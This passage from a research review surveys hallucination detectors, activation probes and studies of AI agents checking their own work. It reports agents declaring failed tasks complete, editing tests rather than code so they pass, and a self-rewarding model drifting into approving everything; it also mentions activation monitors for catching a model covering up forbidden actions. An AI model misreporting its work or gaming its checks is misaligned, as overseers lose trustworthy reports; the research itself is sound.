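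The gap was 15 points in one test and about one point in the others, probably partly because the RAGTruth detector had trained on answers that the same project had labelled. People disagree about whether a mild inference from a document counts as unsupported, and the detector could learn these annotators' standard from their labels. GPT-4 Turbo had only a prompt to work from, and it applied a standard that was too strict.

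In all these tests GPT-4 mostly judged other models' answers, so none of them measures a self-check. They are also getting old. *LettuceDetect*, by Kovács and Recski (2025), reached 79.2% on RAGTruth with a small model that labels individual tokens and processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor. But its comparison with general-purpose models still relied on the GPT-4 Turbo score. The strongest models of December 2026 may well have caught up with the small detector.

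Detectors also score much lower on hard cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Those summaries aren't representative, but the result shows that high average scores can depend on many easy items.

A document-based detector needs a document, and it will pass a false claim if the document contains the same mistake. *Small Agent Can Also Rock!* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes HaluAgent, an agent that finds its own evidence to check single answers, not other agents. It splits the text into sentences, chooses a tool for each claim (such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter), and compares the claim with what the tool returns. The researchers trained small models, including the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2-Chat, on about 2,000 examples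 of such checks, and report results as good as GPT-4's or better. GPT-4 had no tools in that comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the result is due to the training and how much to the search engine.

### Measuring how much several answers disagree

When no evidence is available, a detector can still check whether the generator's answers to the same question are consistent. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well, but a detail it invents tends to change from one answer to the next.

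SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), applies this idea to long answers. The generator answers the same prompt several more times. A small model trained on logical relations between texts then estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict each sentence in the original. The average of these estimates for a sentence is its suspicion score. The method requires only text, so it can be used on closed models.

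Comparing answers word by word would be a poor way to do this for short answers, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), therefore groups answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If the share of answers in group *c* is *p_c*, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

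Suppose a model is asked five times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and three answers mean 1932, one means 1930 and one means 1934. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so *H* is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. The full method also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. A detector flags answers with a high *H*.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with asking the model to judge whether its answer was true, on 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for the model's own judgment. This was good evidence in 2024 that measuring disagreement among a model's answers works better than asking the model to judge them, but that conclusion has not held up well in a larger comparison from 2026.

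The method also has an obvious blind spot. If the model says 1930 all five times, *H* is 0 and the error passes.

### Training a probe on the model's activations

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save some of the hidden states, label each answer as right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden states. The trained probe then estimates the probability that a new answer is wrong, with almost no extra computation.

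Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used this method, which they called SAPLMA, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their classifiers separated true from false statements with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. This result doesn't establish the title's claim, because a working probe shows only that activations differ between right and wrong answers, and that difference could reflect something as simple as how unusual the question is.

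MIND, another probe, uses the last layer's hidden state at the final token and the average of that layer's hidden states over the whole answer. The semantic entropy probe learns to predict from one answer how much several answers would disagree, which would avoid having to generate them.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The results so far came from different questions, models and labels. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 sampling methods, probes and related detectors through the same test. Four open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters answered questions from 17 datasets covering factual questions, summaries, maths, science, code, tool calls and reading in many languages. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

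Two of the 16 methods use the generator to check its own answer. In self-evaluation, the generator receives the question and its answer in a new prompt that tells it to grade strictly, and the score is the probability it assigns to a "correct" verdict. In verbalised confidence, the generator states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Both checks take place in a fresh conversation, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a check in the original conversation might well perform worse.

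The table gives AUROC, averaged over the 17 datasets:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator states its confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Generator judges its answer (self-evaluation) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer was to the model) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
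| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND probe | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The two probes in the table beat self-evaluation on every model, by 2 to 9 points. Two other probes, CCS and the ICR Probe, scored between 0.57 and 0.61, below self-evaluation on all four models. Access to a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector. Li and colleagues make the same point with group averages. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use only text averaged 66.1 points, those that use probabilities averaged 66.5, and those that use activations averaged 65.9.

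Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On tool calls with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 and self-evaluation only 0.63. SAPLMA led by 10 to 26 points on the other three models. It isn't clear why self-evaluation did so badly on tool calls, since the prompt included descriptions of the available tools. On maths, self-evaluation beat both probes on both Qwen models (0.82 against 0.77 and 0.79 on the larger one), perhaps because the model can redo the calculation.

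Self-evaluation also does poorly on retrieval-augmented answers. When Qwen3 14B answered questions from RAGTruth and then judged its own answers, it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the MIND probe scored 0.84. Li and colleagues did not test MiniCheck, Lynx or any other document-based detector, so their results don't show whether a probe or a comparison with the document works better.

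TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it every time and judge it correct on review. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy and self-evaluation both scored 0.55, two other measures of uncertainty across samples scored 0.50 and 0.51, and the SAPLMA probe scored 0.77. But SAPLMA had trained on other questions from the same collection and may have learned to recognize questions about myths.

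The tests used small models, but the dedicated detectors also scored higher than self-evaluation in a partial test on Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over the seven datasets in that test, MIND scored 0.80, SAPLMA 0.76, self-evaluation 0.74 and semantic entropy 0.62. None of the seven involves tool calls, where the gap was widest on the smaller models.

### Why semantic entropy did so badly

Semantic entropy beat self-evaluation by 9 points in 2024 and lost to it by 5 to 13 points in 2026. Different tasks may explain part of the reversal, since semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which suits computer programs poorly. But they can't explain all of it, because both studies included TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems. On Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, semantic entropy scored 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on SVAMP, while self-evaluation scored 0.88 and 0.83.

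Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share, scored 0.76 and 0.77 on the same two datasets using the same five samples. The samples therefore contained useful information, which suggests that the grouping step failed. Li and colleagues replaced the model that usually decides whether two answers imply each other, because it would not run on their system, and they adapted several other methods to fit one pipeline. Their results are a fair test of their own implementation of semantic entropy, but it is less certain that they apply to the original.

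Even so, the other sampling methods didn't consistently beat self-evaluation. SelfCheckGPT matched or narrowly beat it on the Llama models and lost by 8 to 9 points on the Qwen models. Newer models may be better at judging their own answers, or more consistent when they are wrong, and either would make sampling methods perform worse relative to self-evaluation.

### What the probes had that the generators did not

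The comparison between probes and self-evaluation is not quite even. For every dataset, the researchers trained each probe on 60% of the labelled answers and tested it on another 20%. The probe therefore saw hundreds or thousands of examples of how this particular model fails on this particular kind of question. Self-evaluation got no examples at all. (MIND was originally a method that needs no labels, but here it trained on them too.)

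The study's timing runs hint at how much those examples matter. They used at most 100 questions from each of four datasets, which leaves about 60 for training and 20 for testing. In these runs, SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58 and MIND's was 0.63, while self-evaluation scored 0.75. The order was reversed in the full test on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. With so few test questions, the timing-run figures are very noisy, but they fit the idea that a probe needs plenty of labelled data before it's worth using.

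The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini judged whether code was correct by comparing it with a reference solution, without running it. A valid tool call or summary could be mislabeled because it differs from the reference. A probe trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's biases and score higher on test labels that share them, an advantage that self-evaluation lacks.

Li and colleagues also used the test data to set the direction of each method's score, which favours weak methods. A method that ranked sound answers as more suspicious than faulty ones would still end up above 0.5, so a result of 0.55 may mean very little. The best probes, at 0.75 or more, gain little from this.

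Some of the test sets are also very small. The test on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had only 33 answers. Self-evaluation scored 0.87 on Llama 3.2 3B and SAPLMA scored 0.78, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.73 to 0.97 and 0.56 to 0.94). The TriviaQA test had 1,964 answers, and its intervals are narrow enough to separate MIND (0.86) clearly from self-evaluation (0.76).

Once trained, a probe runs quickly. For 100 questions on Llama 3.2 3B, the average time including preparation was 4.6 seconds for SAPLMA, 174 seconds for self-evaluation and 444 seconds for semantic entropy, which needed five extra answers to every question. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds and needs no training. On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity beat self-evaluation by more than three points on average, and it scored 0.83 on that model's tool calls. It is therefore a sensible first method to try for anyone who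 can see the model's token probabilities but has no labelled data.

### A probe for hallucinated tool calls

An early warning about an agent's tool call is especially useful because the system can stop the call before it has any effect. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built a probe to give such warnings in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. Their definition of a hallucinated call includes calling a tool that doesn't exist, choosing an unsuitable one, giving invalid arguments, leaving out required ones, and making up a result instead of calling the tool.

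Healy and colleagues started from a public collection of conversations that contain tool calls, and built five agents for arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. They removed the recorded call from each conversation and had the model produce its own. They labelled the model's call as hallucinated if its tool name or arguments differed from those in the recorded call, after tidying up the format. For example, if the recorded call computes a body mass index from a weight of 70 kg and a height of 1.75 m, a call with a height of 1.57 m is correctly labelled as hallucinated. But a call to a different tool that would have given the same correct result also gets that label, and the researchers acknowledge that their matching can't reliably recognise equivalent calls.

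This labelling takes no human effort beyond the original dataset. It also produces natural errors instead of planted ones.

The probe takes hidden states from the model's last layer at three places: the first token of the tool's name, the tokens of the arguments (averaged), and the closing bracket. Joined together, they form the input

$$z = \left[\, h_{\text{name}} \,;\, \tfrac{1}{k}\textstyle\sum_{t \in \text{args}} h_t \,;\, h_{\text{end}} \,\right]$$

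where *k* is the number of argument tokens. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns *z* into a probability that the call is hallucinated. If the probability exceeds a cutoff, the system can block the call, ask the user or make the model try again. All the hidden states come from the forward pass, the computation that produced the call in the first place, so the model doesn't have to generate anything extra.

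The reported scores may not come from this exact design. The stated input sizes match one hidden state instead of three, so the researchers may have compressed *z* or averaged over all tokens. This probably matters little, because accuracy ranged only from 73.9% to 74.6% when they compared ten ways of summarising the hidden states on Qwen-7B.

The probe's accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4% across the three models. The table compares these results with those of a rule that passes every call and of non-contradiction probability, a sampling method that has the model produce the call three times and checks whether the tool names and arguments agree.

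| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated calls | 24% | 43% | 17% |
| Accuracy if every call passes | 76% | 57% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy of sampling | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Precision of the probe | 86% | 71% | 34% |
| Precision of sampling | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Recall of the probe | 53% | 61% | 62% |
| Recall of sampling | 79% | 73% | 45% |

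On Qwen-7B the probe was less accurate than accepting every call, and two thirds of its alarms were false. It still had some value, because it caught 62% of the bad calls, and in the comparison of ten designs the AUROC on Qwen-7B was about 0.72. But a system that blocked every flagged call would have blocked about 400 good calls out of 2,000 to stop about 200 bad ones.

Healy and colleagues state that their probe has higher recall than the sampling baselines on all three models, but their detailed results show higher recall on hallucinated calls only for Qwen-7B. For the probe, they use recall averaged over sound and hallucinated calls, weighted by how common each is, which is the same as accuracy. For the baselines, they appear to use recall on hallucinated calls alone. In their abstract, they also describe detecting errors in arguments as a particular strength, but they don't break down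 the results by type of error.

Both sides of the comparison have problems. The reported accuracy of sampling on Llama 3.1 8B is 93.5%, but a method with perfect precision and 73% recall would be only about 88.5% accurate on calls of which 43% are hallucinated. The two methods were therefore probably tested on different sets of calls. The design reserves 20% of the data for testing, yet the probe's results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B add up to all 2,411 calls in the dataset. If those results include calls that the probe trained on, its true accuracy is lower than reported.

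This leaves a modest case for the probe, based on speed. Sampling looks more accurate for simple calculators, perhaps because there is usually only one right way to fill in the arguments and agreement is easy to check. Sampling did less well on the more varied tool calls in OpenHalDet, where SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the SAPLMA probe scored 0.86 to 0.93.

Healy and colleagues did not ask the models to check their own calls, so the study doesn't show whether the probe beats a self-check. The best evidence on that point is still SAPLMA's lead of 10 to 30 points over self-evaluation on tool calls, though SAPLMA had the advantage of training on the same dataset. Both studies also assess one call at a time, so they can miss a perfectly formed call that is the wrong next step in a long run.

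### New subjects, new models and closed models

A developer usually wants a probe to work on questions that nobody has labelled yet. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset failed to generalise to others, except partly between tasks that call for similar skills. They concluded that models have no universal internal signal of truth. An agent that searches the web, writes code and fills in forms within one run might need several probes, or one trained on all of those activities.

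A probe is also specific to one model. The activations of Llama and Qwen have different lengths and meanings, so Healy and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and left a shared one to future work. After a model update, the old probe may need new training data. MiniCheck and SelfCheckGPT avoid this problem because they work with text.

Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, which only the developer has for a closed model. Outside users are limited to sampling, document-based detectors, and asking the model to check its own work.

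Anthropic does have that access to its Claude models and has become more interested in using it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards safety work that is useful in the near or medium term. One reason is that monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

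The monitors Lindsey describes are mainly meant to catch misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up a forbidden action, rather than ordinary factual errors. Anthropic already runs in production some monitors based on the model's internal activity, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

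## Agents checking their own work in recorded runs

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its maths, it had no new information beyond its own answer. An agent can get new information by running the program it has written, opening the file it has saved or querying the server it has set up, which makes its self-checks more promising than intrinsic self-correction. But the agent can still test the wrong thing, or repeat its original misunderstanding of the task when it checks the work.

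### Ten agents at the command line

The most direct measurement is the September 2026 study of terminal agents by Luo and colleagues, in which each agent tried every task three times. The researchers graded the first complete solution because the final grade can't show what an agent's checks missed if the agent later repaired those errors.

Three LLMs read each record without seeing the grade. They identified the tool call that completed the first solution, then classified the agent's next checks as showing an error, no error, or nothing usable. The researchers used the majority view. Replaying the run up to that tool call and grading the result worked for 98% of the solutions they tried.

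The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions, although their basic prompt did not tell them to. Despite this checking, they caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. They repaired 49.4% of the errors they caught.

| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Passed solutions that were correct | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% | 27% |
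| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 44% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 31% | 51% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 56% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 63% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% | 78% |

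The bottom four agents in the table are clearly the strongest. They caught a smaller share of their wrong solutions than the other six did (53% against 67% on average), but they repaired 73% of the errors they caught, compared with 34% for the other six. They finish well ahead mainly because they start with fewer errors and fix a larger share of the ones they catch.

"Checked" and "caught" are defined broadly here. Listing a folder to confirm that the output file exists counts as a check, and it counts as a pass if nothing else in that round of checks fails. This helps explain why agents check nearly everything and still pass so many wrong solutions. The LLM readers also counted an error as caught if the output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked it, so the agents may have noticed fewer than 61.4%.

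However, the figure covers only the first round of checks, before any repair. GPT-5.5 improved from 49% to 79% over its runs. The first checks caught half of its wrong solutions, and it repaired three quarters of those, which accounts for only about 19 points of the 30-point gain. Most of the remaining 10 points or so must have come from solutions whose errors the first checks missed, which suggests that later work fixed roughly four in ten of those solutions.

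Each LLM reader alone was right 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs with labels that people had reviewed and corrected. Taking the majority answer should reduce errors, but the main figures could easily be off by a few percentage points.

### What a pass is worth when the agent is usually right

Only about half of the solutions that passed were correct, mainly because just 32% of first solutions were. Suppose instead that an agent with the same checks got 70% of its first solutions right. Out of 1,000 solutions, 700 would be correct and 632 of those would pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 116 would pass. The chance that a passed solution is correct would then be

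$$\frac{632}{632 + 116} \approx 85\%$$

This calculation treats ten agents as one average agent. The result is 81% with GPT-5.5's own rates and 88% with Qwen3.5-9B's. The calculation also assumes that a better agent's checks would catch the same share of errors, which is doubtful given the table.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), a separate group, provide a measured figure to compare with the 85%. In *Done, But Still Working*, they replayed about 6,000 coding runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agents could run the repository's existing tests, and the researchers graded the code with hidden tests. In about 30% of the runs where the agent saw its own tests pass, the hidden tests failed.

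A pass was therefore right about 70% of the time. That may be little better than no check at all, because the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, never reached a correct solution in 30% of all its runs with one of the study's two agent frameworks. However, the models ran with reasoning switched off where possible, and Tsui's results suggest that this makes them worse at correcting themselves.

Asking the agent directly did not help much either. At the first passing test, the researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B whether it wanted to submit its work. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its code already passed the hidden tests in most of the cases where it chose to continue. The agent was too cautious, and its answers didn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

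### Tests that pass on wrong work

Newer models still have this weakness. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features that grow in 2 to 10 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and extends its own earlier code. Hidden tests grade each stage, but the agent never sees the results.

The agent's last test passed in 73.8% of stages. The hidden tests of the new behaviour passed in 52.7% of these stages, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the agent's last test had failed and 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the rates were 68.6% after a passing test and 68.1% after a failing one, so the result of its last test gave almost no indication of whether the code worked.

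This seems to conflict with the terminal study, where a reported error was real more than nine times in ten. The likely explanation is that Luo and colleagues looked at the first round of checks, before the agent had reacted to it, while Wang and colleagues looked at the last test before the agent stopped. An agent that sees a failure will usually keep working until its tests pass, so the failures that remain at the end are mostly ones it has ignored. Only about 200 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests ended with the agent's own test failing.

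In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to a problem that was there before. It had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of these explanations were probably right, since the hidden tests passed in nearly half of the stages that ended this way.

Testing more thoroughly helps less than one might expect. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every requirement, but 45% of those stages still failed the hidden tests. If an agent misreads a requirement, it can write the same misreading into both the code and the test. Wang and colleagues examined 60 cases where such checks had passed and the hidden tests failed, and found that the hidden tests were reasonable in all of them. The specifications stated the expected behaviour in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and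 in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways that agents' checks of their own work can miss errors. The paper covers finite element analysis, which simulates physical objects by dividing them into a mesh of small pieces. One agent's program passed the agent's own tests but failed on a distorted mesh. Other agents relied on general consistency checks, which an incorrect program can also pass. One agent revised its tests but not its program, and the tests then passed even though the program failed three of five benchmark checks. GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests and then changed a formula without testing again.

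Agents notice old errors even less often than new ones. In FeatureArc, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents' tests were also least reliable after a failed stage, when a passing test at the end of the next stage was correct only 24.5% of the time.

### When agents notice their first mistake

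A check at the end of a stage comes late if the agent has been building on an error for dozens of steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where each run first went wrong. They collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were on terminal tasks (which they call computer use), 565 on software issues and 102 on bioinformatics analyses. The software and terminal runs come from older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

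A step counts as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that changes something, rather than just reading a file, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently searched each run for the first such step, and a third settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (0 is agreement by chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

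Rahman and colleagues then had LLM judges read the agent's reasoning after the first mistake. The judges recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong, and whether it did so by itself or in response to an error message.

Among the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% and failed the task in 69.5%. When an agent noticed the mistake, an error message had usually alerted it. Without an error message, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

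Mistakes tended to come in clusters. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering is probably because hard tasks produce many errors, so it doesn't prove that each mistake caused the next. In about 84% of failed runs, the annotators had labelled the last step correct, so a check of that step alone would have found nothing wrong.

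These findings are less firm than the labels behind them. Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and self-detection, and their comparisons between types of task, "directional" because the samples are smaller. Their draft is also unfinished, with missing references to figures and an appendix, and a note in the discussion that marks the recovery and cross-domain analyses as pending.

Treating each run as having a single first mistake is also a simplification, because in 43% of failed runs the annotators found no decisive mistake, only a gradual decline. "Recovery" means that the agent eventually solved the task, which could also happen because the mistake didn't matter much.

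### What the environment reports back

In that study, software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of runs but solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A software repository comes with tests, so a failing test or an error report can expose a mistake, and a passing test can confirm the repair. The agent doesn't need to detect that its earlier reasoning was wrong. Many terminal tasks have no such tests, so an agent may detect that something has gone wrong but have no way to check whether its next attempt is right.

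Within each type of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Pooling the two types of task would make noticing look harmful, because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where recovery was rare.

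This fits the feedback explanation but doesn't establish it. The terminal tasks may have been harder, and terminals also print plenty of error messages. The software agents may also have noticed more errors than the records show, because one of their frameworks, OpenHands, doesn't show the agent's reasoning. An agent that noticed an error without mentioning it would appear to have missed it.

The terminal study also gives some evidence that noticing errors matters for newer models. GPT-5.5 repaired 75% of the errors that its first checks exposed, but only around 40% of those they missed. One study follows a single mistaken step and the other a complete solution, so their results aren't directly comparable, but mistakes on tasks from the same benchmark family now look easier to recover from than a 19% recovery rate suggests.

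Other work supports the view that agents depend on what their environment reports. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent worked in business-management software that raised an error when the agent used a wrong field name or sent badly formed data, but not when it made a poor business decision or broke company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whatever the quality of its work. In one case it made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote code that followed it. The code ran without errors, so testing whether it ran would not have caught the hallucination.

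Feedback can be wrong as well as missing. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web agents on sites that the researchers had tampered with. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request and received a forged success message. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status, which would have exposed the forgery. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those declarations, respectively, were wrong.

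An agent's self-check is therefore only as reliable as the evidence it collects. Even an agent that doesn't notice its mistakes can do well when someone else has written relevant tests. Without such tests, an agent has to decide for itself how to test for success, and the runs described here give little reason to trust the result.

### Training agents to check themselves

Agents may check their work badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Luo and colleagues tried to train this skill with a method called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. A small model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same conversation and environment, checks the solution, repairs any defects and checks it again. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the official evaluator and train the student to imitate the stronger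 model's part.

The researchers instruct the stronger model not to derive the expected result from the program under test or count an earlier claim of success as evidence. If a check fails, the model must first consider whether the check itself is at fault. The researchers delete these instructions before training so that the student learns to check carefully without them.

For comparison, they also trained each student on complete runs by GLM-5.2 for the same tasks, about 7,500 per student. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first attempt:

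| Student and test | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, terminal tasks | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, terminal tasks | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, terminal tasks | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
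| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On terminal tasks, the gains range from 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training on complete runs produced smaller gains and made all three students worse at software issues, which were not part of the training. Luo and colleagues argue that a student needs to see how to handle the kinds of errors it makes, and that a stronger model's runs contain different ones. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the student did best when the solutions in its training runs were its own (33.3%) and worst when GLM-5.2 had written them (29.2%). Solutions from two other Qwen models came in between, but those results varied by four to five points from run to run, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at most.

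It is less clear that the students became better at detecting errors. On average, their first solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, and the improvement they made after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. That 7.2-point increase combines detection with repair, so better repair alone could have produced it. The table of ten agents shows that detection and repair don't have to improve together.

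*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) takes another approach, using reinforcement learning to reward a model alternately for solving problems and for correctly judging its own recent answers. The title's claim is about reasoning problems, not long agent runs.

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar for an agent model with 560 billion parameters. When the model stops improving at its tasks, training switches to a phase in which the model grades its own runs. Meituan added this phase because it observed that even models capable of producing good runs often struggle to tell whether those runs are correct. It reports that the phase speeds up training and improves the model's work, but gives no separate figures for it, so readers can't tell how much the phase contributed to the model's results.

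Training on self-checks can also go wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses a model's own verdicts as its reward, describes a collapse in which the model approves nearly everything it produces. The model's judgement has the same biases as its answers, and it can earn a higher reward by becoming more lenient instead of better. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using an official evaluator to select which runs to train on. That is possible only for tasks with a reliable evaluator, where an agent least needs to rely on its own judgement.

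## General-purpose models judging other agents' runs

When a task has no reliable evaluator, a developer can give the record of an agent's run to a second model and ask it what went wrong. The second model usually can't repeat the agent's commands or open its files, so it has to find the error by reading the record. Researchers have built several benchmarks for this kind of judging, and most models do poorly on them.

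These low scores don't prove that models can't check their own work, because the judge was usually reading a run that another model had produced. The two tasks are easy to confuse. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the Who&When benchmark, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) described judging a run without the correct answer as "a form of self-reflection", and their main judge, GPT-4o, was also the model used in most of the runs.

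In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had eight models look for errors in runs by o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the eight judges, and its review of its own runs was the only self-check in the design. That check has no score because those runs averaged over 700,000 tokens and the model's context window holds 200,000.

AgentHallu, from Liu and colleagues, and HALUCHECK, the benchmark that Qiu and colleagues built by planting errors, are newer:

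| Benchmark | Who produced the runs | Judges | Judges that had produced some of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (May 2025) | Mostly teams of GPT-4o agents | GPT-4o, with several others on a subset | GPT-4o |
| TRAIL (May 2025) | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Eight models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no score on its own runs) |
| AgentHallu (January 2026) | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for almost two thirds, five other models for the rest | 13 models | GPT-5 (55 of 693 runs), Qwen3-32B (60), Llama 3.3 70B (44) |
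| HALUCHECK (November 2026) | Agents in public datasets, with errors added by three open models | 14 models | None of the judges wrote the planted errors |

### Spotting a faulty run

Liu and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks on trivia, graduate-level science, competition maths, general assistance and tool-calling tasks. They discarded runs that stopped without an answer or had fewer than three steps. Four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) then judged whether and where each run went wrong, and the researchers discarded every run on which all four agreed. Only the 693 disputed runs remain, so judges would probably do better on ordinary runs.

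Ten annotators with graduate-level training labelled the runs. To help them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted solutions from the correct answers, and LLMs suggested which step was at fault. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also the best judges, and the labels may slightly favour them.

GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, 70.2%. It judged 70.6% of the runs correctly, while a judge that flagged every run would have been correct on 63.9%. These figures and GPT-5's average recall over the two classes (73.2%) imply that it flagged 64% of the faulty runs and 17% of the sound ones. The same calculation implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 81% of the faulty runs and 52% of the sound ones.

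Qiu and colleagues planted the errors in HALUCHECK by having three open models rewrite one turn of each run and adjust the later turns to match. In one run, a database query returned an author's ID as 5, and the altered version has 8 instead. All three models had to approve an altered run before it went into the benchmark.

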